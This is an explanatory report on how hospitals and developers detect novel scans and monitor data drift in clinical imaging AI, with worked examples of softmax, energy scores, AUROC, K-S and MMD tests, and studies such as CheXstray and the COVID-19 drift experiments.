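# Novelty detection and drift monitoring for clinical imaging AI

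## What makes a scan new to a medical imaging model?

Clinical imaging AI is software that reads medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, and gives a clinician a diagnosis, a probability or an outline around a lesion. Most of it consists of neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. Developers test a network on scans like the ones it learned from, and the test results hold for similar scans. In hospitals, the software also receives different kinds of scans because staff send the wrong image, departments buy new machines or new diseases appear, and it still gives an answer every time.

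Hospitals and developers can run two kinds of check on a deployed model, which is an AI model in clinical use whose weights stay fixed between approved updates. Novelty detection checks whether a single scan is of a kind that was missing from the model's training data. Drift monitoring compares batches of scans, model answers or errors over time with those from a reference period. Novelty detection requires a definition of "new", and researchers do not agree on one.

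### Why a classifier always gives an answer

Take a classifier for adult chest X-rays with three labels: normal, bacterial pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Its developers trained it in 2018 on frontal films of adults from one hospital's machines. For each film the network computes one raw score per label. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For three logits z1, z2 and z3, the probability of label i is

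p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2) + exp(z3)).

Suppose the model receives a knee film and produces logits of 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 11% normal, 82% pneumonia and 7% effusion. They add up to 100% because softmax divides by the total, so no probability is left for "none of these". Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a knee film that weakly matches every class can get the same 82% as a textbook pneumonia with much higher logits.

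The knee is a common example in this field. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses it for a model that can only output "normal" or "pneumonia". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) had already made the general point that a softmax network always has a most likely class. In that paper's experiments, rejecting images when even the most likely class had a low probability helped somewhat but was a weak way to catch unknowns. Other researchers had already built meaningless images that networks classify with high confidence. Adding an "other" label does not solve the problem, since developers can only fill it with the unknowns they thought of.

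Not every model has this design. Many chest X-ray models score each finding separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. Given a knee X-ray, such a model can report every finding as absent, and a busy reader may well take that result to mean a healthy chest. Some newer models have no fixed label list. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which models had to recognise six chest findings that the organisers had kept out of training. This flexibility reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to name each finding to look for, and a list of chest findings would not include a knee.

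### Four films the classifier never learned from

The 2018 classifier might receive an X-ray of a knee, a child's chest, an adult chest imaged with a new detector, or an adult with COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when the developers collected their data.

The knee film is clearly new, because no answer on the list could be right. Mistakes like this do happen. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions external-eye photographs and even chest radiographs being fed by mistake into software for retinal images, and Zamzmi and colleagues cite earlier work that found frequent labelling errors in CT exams.

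The labels still apply to the child's film, since a child's chest can also be normal or have pneumonia, but the anatomy differs. Small children have a visible thymus, a gland in front of the heart. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a test of a commercial adult tool on children, suggests that software can mistake the gland's shadow for an enlarged heart. The tool did better at ages 7 to 14 than at ages 2 to 6. For *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, researchers trained classifiers for enlarged hearts on four adult datasets and ran them on healthy children. Among patients under 11, false positives rose as age fell (a correlation of −0.93), whichever dataset the model was trained on. Matching the contrast of the children's films to the adult ones did not fix the problem, so the cause is probably more than the images' overall look.

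The film from the new detector is the opposite case. The patient and the disease are familiar, and only the noise, contrast or processing has changed, which a radiologist might not notice.

The COVID-19 film looks like an ordinary adult chest film from a familiar machine, but the 2018 classifier has no COVID-19 label. How new the film is depends partly on how specific the developers made their labels, since a broad "pneumonia" label would arguably cover it. It also depends on the model, since the film would be routine for the classifier described in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), which has COVID-19 as one of its three classes and roughly 20,000 COVID-19 films in its data.

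### In-distribution, novel, near and far

A novel scan is of a kind missing from the deployed model's training data. Machine-learning papers call such a scan out-of-distribution (OOD), and a scan of the kind the model learned from in-distribution. "Distribution" here means the joint probability distribution of images and their correct labels. A detector computes a novelty score s(x) for a scan x, which is higher the less the scan resembles the training data, and flags the scan when s(x) exceeds a threshold.

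"Of a kind missing" is loose wording. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported finding no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for everyday photographs. Under their definition, a second distribution is OOD if it hardly overlaps the first. More precisely, for any share below 100%, say 99%, some region of picture-and-label space must hold more than that share of the second distribution and an arbitrarily small part of the first.

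This test is demanding, and even the child's film may not pass it. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children make up under 1% of the images in the large NIH and MIMIC-CXR datasets and about 3% of those in PadChest. If even half a percent of a model's training distribution is children's films, any region that contains most children's films also contains a fixed, non-zero part of that distribution, so the definition classes them as rare rather than novel. The difference matters little to a hospital, because a model that learned from a few hundred children among a hundred thousand adults has had little chance to learn what a child's chest looks like.

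Researchers also grade novelty by distance. Near-OOD scans resemble the training data, such as scans of the same organ with an unseen disease. Far-OOD images look very different, such as scans of another body region or a photograph of a cat. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) cites a typical near-OOD test, in which a classifier trained to separate enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs receives chest films with fractures. Papers draw the line between near and far differently. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) define near-OOD images as differing only in what they show, while far-OOD images also have an obviously different style. Zhang and colleagues kept the two names in a later version, but they could not draw the line by meaning for their largest dataset, which has 1,000 categories, so they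 sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is practical, but it means that near-OOD is harder by definition for that dataset.

### Abnormal is not the same as new

A scan is novel to a model if it differs from the training data, whether or not it shows the abnormalities radiologists look for. If the training data contained thousands of similar tumours, a scan that shows one is in-distribution, and a novelty detector should not flag it. A scan of a healthy child's chest is novel to a classifier trained on adult scans.

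Anomaly detection in medical imaging usually means finding disease as a departure from healthy scans. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by purpose. They treat finding disease as a clinical task in its own right, whereas OOD detection assists a model that already has a task by identifying inputs unsuitable for it. They therefore exclude disease-finding from their survey, although some papers call it OOD detection too.

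Open-set recognition is more closely related to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It requires one system both to reject classes it never learned and to classify the known ones accurately. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the two as the same problem for ordinary classifiers, but tested differently. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers use other datasets as the unknowns. Their survey restricts "novelty detection" to detecting new classes, with no requirement to classify the known ones, but few writers follow this usage. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, observe that the literature also calls novelty detection open-set recognition, outlier detection or anomaly detection. This report uses "novelty detection" as a synonym for OOD detection.

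The term "novelty detection" already had two meanings in the 1990s. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) asked whether a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and identified input unlike the training data as an important potential source of error. Bishop proposed a way to measure novelty, related it to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. This is novelty detection in today's sense, a check on another model. A year later, *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms* (Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues, 1995) used the term for finding possible tumours. British screening produced three million mammograms a year, but databases held very few with masses, and a classifier trained in the standard way would have ignored such a rare class. Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues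 therefore fitted a description of normality to the plentiful mammograms without masses and tested new images against it. Hong and colleagues would classify this as anomaly detection.

### Three ways to sort new scans

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted novel scans into three groups by what went wrong before the scan reached the model. The first group is inputs unrelated to the task, such as a wrist film or an MRI scan sent to a chest X-ray model. The second is incorrectly prepared inputs, such as a blurred film, a side view in place of a frontal one, or a scan taken with a changed acquisition protocol. The third is inputs missing from the training data because of how that data was selected, typically unseen diseases. For their chest X-ray test, they trained on ten conditions and held back four others (enlarged heart, nodule,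 mass and collapsed lung) to serve as the unseen diseases. They put children's films in the second group, which is odd because those films were not incorrectly prepared.

The OpenOOD scheme sorts images by label. If the correct label is not on the model's list, the image is OOD, either near or far. If the label is on the list and only the appearance has changed, the image is "covariate-shifted in-distribution". For example, a good classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurry photo.

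Hong and colleagues group new scans by which of seven factors changed. A change of modality (the type of imaging) or body area is a contextual shift. A new class of disease or other target is a semantic shift. A change in any of the other four factors (imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group) is a covariate shift, which changes the image but not the class of target.

| Image sent to the adult chest X-ray classifier | Cao and colleagues | OpenOOD scheme | Hong and colleagues |
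|---|---|---|---|
| Knee film | Unrelated input | Far-OOD | Contextual shift |
| Child's chest film | Incorrectly prepared input | Covariate-shifted in-distribution | Covariate shift |
| Film from a new detector | Incorrectly prepared input | Covariate-shifted in-distribution | Covariate shift |
| Film with an unseen disease | Unseen input | Near-OOD | Semantic shift |
| CT slice with a known disease | Unrelated input | Covariate-shifted in-distribution | Contextual shift |

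The schemes conflict in the last row, which is the basis of Hong and colleagues' case. A CT slice from a patient with a disease on the label list and a low-contrast X-ray of the same disease both have valid labels, so a scheme based on labels groups them together. But the X-ray classifier has a fair chance of classifying the low-contrast X-ray correctly, while its output on the CT slice can't be trusted. The slice is a cross-section rather than a projection through the whole chest, and Hong and colleagues would reject it outright.

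Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) accept the objection but not the new taxonomy, which they think has no place for some shifts in meaning, such as tissue from dogs instead of humans. Their set of medical benchmarks, *OpenMIBOOD*, is modelled on OpenOOD and keeps its categories, except that a change of context makes a dataset near-OOD if one can reasonably expect unreliable answers. One of their models separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on T1-weighted MRI. For this model, they count T2-weighted MRI, a different setting of the same technique, as covariate-shifted in-distribution. They count CT scans from the same study as near-OOD because CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly. Sources therefore differ on whether the CT slice in the chest example is unrelated, in-distribution, contextual or near-OOD.

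The definition of "novel" affects how novelty detectors are scored. In the broader of the two tests that Zhang and colleagues run, flagging the child's film or the film from the new detector counts as an error, since both are in-distribution by their rule. Gutbrod and colleagues test whether a novelty detector can tell such films from ordinary ones, so the same flag counts as correct. In their survey, Yang and colleagues take the first view for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones, including medical image classification, where a model may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. The wider meaning of "novel", which covers all four films, seems the safer default for a hospital, because staff can decide that films from the new detector are harmless only if they know about them.

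### Scoring a detector

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of novel scans that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution scans that it flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen novel scan higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation.

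Suppose five ordinary adult films get novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, while the knee film scores 9, the child's film 7, the new-detector film 5 and the COVID-19 film 2.5. A detector that flags scores above 4.5 flags three of the four novel films and one of the five ordinary ones, so its sensitivity is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 eliminates the false alarms but reduces sensitivity to 50%. Lowering it to 2.2 flags all four novel films but increases the false-alarm rate to 60%.

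AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of pairs, each with one novel and one ordinary film, in which the novel film is ranked as more novel. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The knee film and the child's film each rank above all five ordinary films, the new-detector film above four and the COVID-19 film above two, which makes 16 of 20, or 80%. For the knee film alone the figure is 100%, and for the COVID-19 film it is 40%, worse than guessing. Results therefore mean little unless the reader knows which kind of novelty was tested. The published version of the FDA work, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), reported a sensitivity of 98.4% for other radiographs among chest films and 85.4% for children's chest films among adult ones.

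Papers often add a fourth number, FPR@95, which has two definitions. Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of novel images. Yang and colleagues, in the first OpenOOD, treat in-distribution images as positive, so theirs is the share of novel images the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. With only nine films in the example above, 95% of the positive class has to mean all of it, and the first definition gives 60% and the second 50%.

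## How does novelty detection differ from drift monitoring?

A novelty detector and a drift monitor can use the same numbers, such as the novelty scores of a week's scans, and still detect different problems. The drift monitor averages the scores over a batch, which hides a few extreme scans but reveals a small change that all the scans share.

### Three strange scans, or a thousand slightly strange ones

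Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 scans each week, and their novelty scores normally follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weekly mean varies by chance, and the typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is 1/√1000, or about 0.032.

One week, three of the scans are novel and score 4 each. They add 12 to the week's total, which moves the mean by 0.012. This is under half a standard error, so the week looks ordinary to anyone watching the mean. Ordinary scans score above 4 only about three times in 100,000, or once in roughly 30 weeks at this hospital, so a detector that checks each scan can pick out all three. The mean would move by two standard errors only if about 16 such scans arrived in the same week.

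Now suppose instead that a software update on the X-ray machines adds 0.3 to every score. The mean moves by over nine standard errors, too far to be plausibly due to chance, but hardly any single scan looks odd. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags about 1.4 ordinary scans in a normal week and about 3.5 after the update, but about one normal week in six has three or more flags. Counting flags also doesn't distinguish drift from novel scans, since the week with three novel scans would produce about 4.4 flags.

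A shift like the 0.3 one occurred at Clalit Health Services in Israel, although in a laboratory value rather than an image. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a Clalit model that uses 48 inputs to predict which chronic patients will be hospitalized within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. Clalit monitored the distribution of each input, and in mid-2023 it detected a shift in patients' latest results for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), a blood enzyme. Investigators traced the shift to a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. The distribution kept moving for at least another year, presumably because each patient's latest value changed only at the next blood test.

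Each new value was probably unremarkable on its own, so checking patients one at a time would have flagged little. The drift also had only a small effect on risk scores. When Noori and colleagues simulated the model with and without a correction, nearly 10% of patients had risk scores that were off by more than 0.1 percentage points after 18 months, and about 1% were off by more than one point. They note that the same drift in a more important input could have had a larger effect.

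In *CheXstray*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) point out that outliers and dataset drift can each occur without the other. The two kinds of alarm also call for different responses. If one scan is novel, staff can set aside the model's answer for that scan and keep using the model. If the incoming scans have drifted as a group, staff may have to withdraw or retrain the model.

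### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers sort drift by which part of the data's distribution has changed. Write x for an image and y for its correct label. P(x) is the distribution of images that arrive, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y|x) is the chance of each label given the image. The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, use these terms to define the three standard kinds of shift.

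In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* gives an example. A vendor ran ten known stroke patients through its CT software, which identified one of them. Mayo's physicists had reduced the radiation dose to 25% of the industry standard, which changed the signal-to-noise ratio, and the vendor had not trained its software on such images. The patients had still had strokes, so the correct labels were unaffected. This mismatch existed from the start rather than developing over time, but the mathematics is the same. The example also shows that a model can fail even when P(y|x) stays the same. Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, explain that a model trained on finite data may fit well where training images were common and badly where the new images lie.

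In label shift, also called prevalence shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. A flu season brings more pneumonia, but the pneumonia films look like those from other months. The model's probabilities can still become wrong. For example, a faint shadow might be nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. A patient whose film has that shadow has a 50% chance of pneumonia when 10% of patients have the disease, and a 79% chance when 30% do. A model with fixed weights will still output about 50% after prevalence rises.

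In concept shift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Suppose a new guideline lowers the threshold for calling a lung nodule suspicious from 8 mm to 6 mm. The hospital's CT scans are the same as before, but the correct label for some of them has changed.

Real changes can fit more than one definition. The LDH kit changed the distribution of an input, which looks like covariate shift. But if the same patient now gets a different LDH value, a given value also implies a different risk than before, so P(y|x) has changed too.

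### Why an unseen disease fits none of them

COVID-19 fits these categories even less well. Before 2020, no chest films showed it. A covariate shift would have required the chance of COVID-19 given any image to stay at zero. A label shift would have required COVID-19 films to look the same as before, but there were no earlier ones. A concept shift would have required the mix of images to stay the same, but films with hazy patches in both lungs became much more common. Prenner and Kainz unintentionally illustrate the difficulty. They list a new pandemic disease as a cause of covariate shift, but half a page later their example of concept shift is the relabelling of certain hazy patches from bacterial pneumonia to COVID-19.

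The definitions also omit the set of classes the model can predict. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the new share of each class from a classifier's predictions and then correct the classifier. This works for a flu season, which changes how common the known classes are. But reweighting can't make a classifier predict "COVID-19" if its only classes are "normal", "bacterial pneumonia" and "pleural effusion".

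Guan and colleagues have a separate category, the data anomaly, for a single input outside the support of the training distribution, meaning the region where training data can occur. They describe drift as a soft failure, in which performance usually declines gradually, and an anomaly as a hard failure, in which one input can produce a confident mistake. A knee film sent to a chest model fits the anomaly category well, but a COVID-19 film may not, because it can look enough like another viral pneumonia to fall inside the support. A detector that receives only the image can flag such a film only if the disease leaves some distinguishing visible trace.

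### How a drift monitor compares two batches

A drift monitor compares a reference sample, usually scans like those developers used to validate the model, with a current sample, such as scans from the past 30 days. It raises an alarm when the difference between them exceeds a limit, which can be set using a control chart. Even a small chest film of 224 × 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, far too many to compare reliably using a few hundred films, so most monitors first reduce each film to a short list of numbers.

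For a single number per scan, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test. For any value z, compute the share of reference scans at or below z and the share of current scans at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|.

With 1,000 scans in each sample, a gap above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. Adding 0.3 to every novelty score, as in the earlier example, creates a gap of about 0.12. Three novel scans out of 1,000 can change the gap by at most 0.003, so the K-S test is no better than the weekly mean at detecting them. When each scan has several numbers, the monitor can test each one separately with a stricter significance threshold. Under the Bonferroni correction, the result for a model with 14 outputs is significant only if at least one output has a p-value below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

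Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers at once. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical scans and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. Then

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the current sample − 2 × average k between them.

If scans have an average similarity of 0.60 within the reference, 0.62 within the current sample and 0.55 across the two, the result is 0.12. To judge whether that is large, the monitor shuffles the scans between the samples many times and recomputes the result each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a result at least as large as the original.

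Black-box shift detection (BBSD) compares the deployed model's outputs in the two periods. It requires no correct labels for the new scans and no access to the model's inner layers. Lipton and colleagues proposed the method, which has a mathematical basis for label shift, a change in the mix of diseases. If different mixes of diseases always lead to different mixes of answers, any change in the mix of diseases must appear in the answers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared BBSD with alternatives on small pictures of digits and everyday objects. The alternatives included autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They simulated many shifts, such as added noise and missing classes. Tests on a classifier's outputs worked best overall, even when the change was not a label shift.

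That result is not guaranteed, because reducing an image to a few numbers can give many different images the same values. The images can therefore change while the distribution of the numbers stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that it rarely happens unless someone arranges it. They also state that their method cannot decide whether any given sample is in-distribution. The closest they come to doing so is with a domain classifier, a network trained to tell current scans from reference scans. If it does better than chance on scans held back from its training, the stream has changed, and the scans it most confidently assigns to the current period show what the change looks like. However, these scans are typical examples of the drift and may not include a lone knee film.

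### CheXstray's single number

A hospital could run dozens of such tests every day, and somebody would have to read the results. Soin and colleagues built CheXstray to combine them. It uses the metadata in each image file (such as the patient's age and sex, the view, the machine's manufacturer and the X-ray exposure), a compressed code for the image, and the model's probability for each finding. The code comes from a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that gives similar images similar codes. CheXstray applies a K-S test to continuous values and a chi-square test, which compares counts, to categories such as sex. It uses the size of each difference rather than the p-value, which the team found too noisy.

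The measures come in different units, so CheXstray subtracts each one's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both taken from a validation period. It then adds them up, giving more weight to measures that moved together with the model's accuracy on labelled validation data. It sets the signs so that a falling total means less agreement with the reference.

Soin and colleagues tested this on 2014 data from PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection that preserves the order of the exams, using 30-day windows that moved forward one day at a time. Their model had been trained only on frontal films. When they added side views to the stream to simulate a failed filter, the model's average AUROC (how well it separates films with and without a finding) fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85, and the combined metric dropped to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUROC was about 0.75 and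 the combined metric was about −8.

In another test, they added three children's films for every adult film, with no metadata available. The metric dropped much more than the model's accuracy on pneumonia did. They consider this desirable because regulators rarely clear such models for children, and a hospital should be told about a large influx of children's films in any case. However, the changes in these tests were enormous, so the tests give little evidence about a stream with three children's films in a thousand, and the combined number would not identify those films.

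### What average accuracy missed when COVID-19 arrived

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is often cited because it examines real drift, which is harder to arrange than simulated drift. The study used 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Its model reported 14 findings and had been fine-tuned on 10,000 X-rays from early 2016. Software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports.

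The team compared ordinary accuracy tracking with three drift detectors based on MMD. The first used 512 numbers per film from an autoencoder, the second used the model's 14 outputs (BBSD), and the third combined both. For the COVID-19 experiment, they repeatedly drew 500 films from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed during the first wave. This is not very surprising, because the labels did not include COVID-19, so a film presumably counted as a success if the model reported the hazy patches correctly. The combined detector raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and again when the wave ended, though with a delay. The alarm cannot be attributed to COVID-19 alone, because patients with other illnesses were staying away from hospital at the same time, which also changed the mix of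 films. The detector showed only that something had changed, so a person still had to find out what it was.

Averages hid other changes too. When the team raised the share of patients from one hospital site in its samples, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking every finding separately is more sensitive, but the team found it noisy and tiring to follow.

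The drift detectors also had limits. With 4,000 films in each sample, the combined detector responded when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to make up an extra 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they worry that such monitors may protect some groups of patients better than others. Detection also depended on sample size. An extra 40% of men was detectable with 4,000 films, but no surplus they tried was detectable with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 films. For COVID-19, 500 films were enough, which suggests that the pandemic was a large change.

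A drift alarm is a reason to check the model, since drift may or may not be harmful. The title of a paper on chest X-ray monitoring, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, makes this distinction.

### Identifying the kind of shift

The right repair for drift depends on its cause. Recalibrating the model's probabilities may be enough if pneumonia has become more common, but it can make them worse if a new scanner has changed the images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for telling these cases apart without labels for the new scans, tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

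It relies on different tests responding to different shifts. In the experiments, tests on the model's outputs were best at detecting a change in prevalence, while tests on image features were better at detecting new scanners or a different mix of patients. With 250 mammography exams, for example, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while the feature tests detected at least 80% unless the feature network was untrained. The most sensitive features came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. The deployed model's own features were less sensitive to subtle changes, probably because training had concentrated them on the disease.

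The method first runs both tests. If either finds a shift, it proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate from the model's outputs how common each class now is.
2. Resample the reference scans so that their classes have the same proportions.
3. Compare image features again. If the difference has disappeared, prevalence explains it.
4. If the difference remains, there is covariate shift. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

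With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 95% of the time and mixed shifts 85% of the time. With 500 images (250 exams for mammography), it identified scanner changes 89% of the time. When nothing had changed, the detection step raised a false alarm in about 5% of trials on most datasets, as designed.

These results conflict with those of Kore and colleagues on one point. In the Canadian data, the output test was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, even for changes in patients' age and sex, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues found that output tests detected under 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest film patients. The models may account for the difference, because fourteen findings carry more information about the patients than a single pneumonia score does. The Canadian samples were also larger. A hospital with a single-purpose model should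 probably not rely on output tests alone.

The method has only three possible diagnoses: prevalence shift, covariate shift or both. The team created all the test cases by resampling existing datasets, and none involved an unseen disease. With one, step 1 would divide the new patients among the known classes, some difference in the features would probably remain, and the method would report a covariate shift. Staff might then look for a faulty scanner. (The paper's formal definition of prevalence shift holds P(y|x) fixed, where most authors hold P(x|y) fixed, but the experiments resample by label and so follow the usual meaning.)

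### Concept shift requires labels

None of the tests described so far can detect a pure concept shift, however sensitive they are. A novelty score s(x), the image's features, and the outputs of a model with fixed weights all depend only on the image. In a pure concept shift, P(x) stays the same, so the distributions of these numbers do too, and each test compares two samples from the same distribution.

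In the lung nodule example, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 CT scans in a typical week show a largest nodule between 6 and 8 mm, and the model calls them all benign. Those answers were correct under the old guideline, but once the new one takes effect, the model makes 50 more errors a week and its accuracy falls by five percentage points. The scans are no more novel than before, and the model gives the same answers in the same proportions. CheXstray would not react either, and Soin and colleagues state that they assume the concept is fixed.

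Finding such a change requires correct labels from after it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose comparing images and labels jointly across the two periods. If the images alone have not changed, a difference in the pairs means that P(y|x) has. A simpler approach is to track errors. The hospital chooses a performance measure M, such as accuracy, and the largest drop τ that it considers clinically acceptable, then tests whether

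M_before − M_now > τ.

Measuring a model's performance on labelled scans detects harm from any kind of shift, provided the scans represent the patients. But it is slow, since a biopsy result or second reading may arrive weeks after the scan, and experts' time is expensive. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

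Labels can also mislead. In a scenario adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital labels the scans of 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. The model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the audited error rate is 9.2%. If the patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the audited rate stays at 9.2% until the hospital changes the sample. An input monitor would help by showing that the patients had changed. It would not help if the software that extracts labels from reports still applied the 8 mm rule, because the labels and the model would be out of date in the same way and still agree.

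## How can the model's own outputs and features reveal a novel scan?

Correct labels may take weeks to arrive, but a novelty score can be ready as soon as the deployed model has processed a scan. The scores that need the least extra computation use numbers the model already computes. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they are applied after training, without changing the network's weights, which must stay fixed in a deployed model.

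A typical classifier handles a scan in three steps. Its inner layers turn the image into a feature vector h, often several hundred numbers long. A final layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b to give the logits, z = Wᵀh + b. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. A novelty score can use the output of any step, but if a product reports only probabilities, the hospital needs the vendor's help to compute a score from logits or features.

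### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is one minus the probability of the most likely class:

s(x) = 1 − max p_i.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using a classifier's top probability to detect novel inputs, as a baseline for later methods to beat. One of the paper's classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which would be badly misleading if read as the chance of a correct answer. But a novelty score only has to rank noise as more novel than real digits. The top probability did this with an AUROC of 90%, because the classifier was even more confident about most real digits. Typed letters were harder to tell from digits, with an AUROC of 85%.

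This score is weak because it measures doubt between the known classes. An adult chest X-ray on the border between pneumonia and effusion may get 50% for each, even though the training data contained hundreds like it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the image is of a known kind. A low top probability is evidence of the first kind of uncertainty, but only sometimes of the second. In the OpenMIBOOD medical benchmarks, Gutbrod and colleagues found that this score had an average AUROC of 53% on near-OOD images, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

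### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For a model with K classes, the energy of a scan is

E(x) = −log(exp(z1) + exp(z2) + … + exp(zK)),

and a higher energy means a more novel scan. (The full definition includes a scaling constant, the temperature, set to 1 here.)

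Suppose a two-class model produces the logits (6, 2) for one scan and (1, −3) for another. The logits differ by 4 in both cases, so softmax gives both scans the same top probability, 1/(1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982. Energy is the negative of the log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. It is −6.02 for the first scan and −1.02 for the second. The second scan has weaker logits and therefore higher energy, so it looks more novel.

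A short formula connects the two scores:

log(max p_i) = max z_i + E(x).

For the logits (6, 2), the log of the top probability is 6 − 6.018 = −0.018. Familiar scans tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and novel scans. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier of everyday photographs. Its top probability was 1.0 for a photograph of a known kind and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

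Training raises the correct class's logit relative to the others. Because the largest logit dominates the sum, Liu and colleagues argue that this lowers the energy of training images overall. They also describe energy as aligned with how probable an image is, which is too strong a claim for a standard classifier. Its training loss stays the same if every logit for a scan rises by the same amount, so the loss does not determine their overall level, which energy depends on. Training therefore often gives familiar scans low energy but does not guarantee it. On OpenMIBOOD's near-OOD images, energy averages 49%, which is below softmax and no better than guessing.

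### Disagreement under dropout or across an ensemble

Another approach is to run several slightly different versions of the network on the same scan and measure how much their answers differ. Small changes to the network should not matter much when the training data determines the answer, but the data puts few limits on the answer for a new kind of scan, so the versions may well disagree.

Monte Carlo dropout produces such versions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step. Developers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and pass the same scan through the network T times, each time with different units set to zero. The average of the T answers is the prediction, and their spread measures the model's uncertainty.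 The paper shows that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over many plausible sets of weights instead of using a single set. The method needs no new training if the network was trained with dropout, but some common designs, such as standard residual networks, don't include it.

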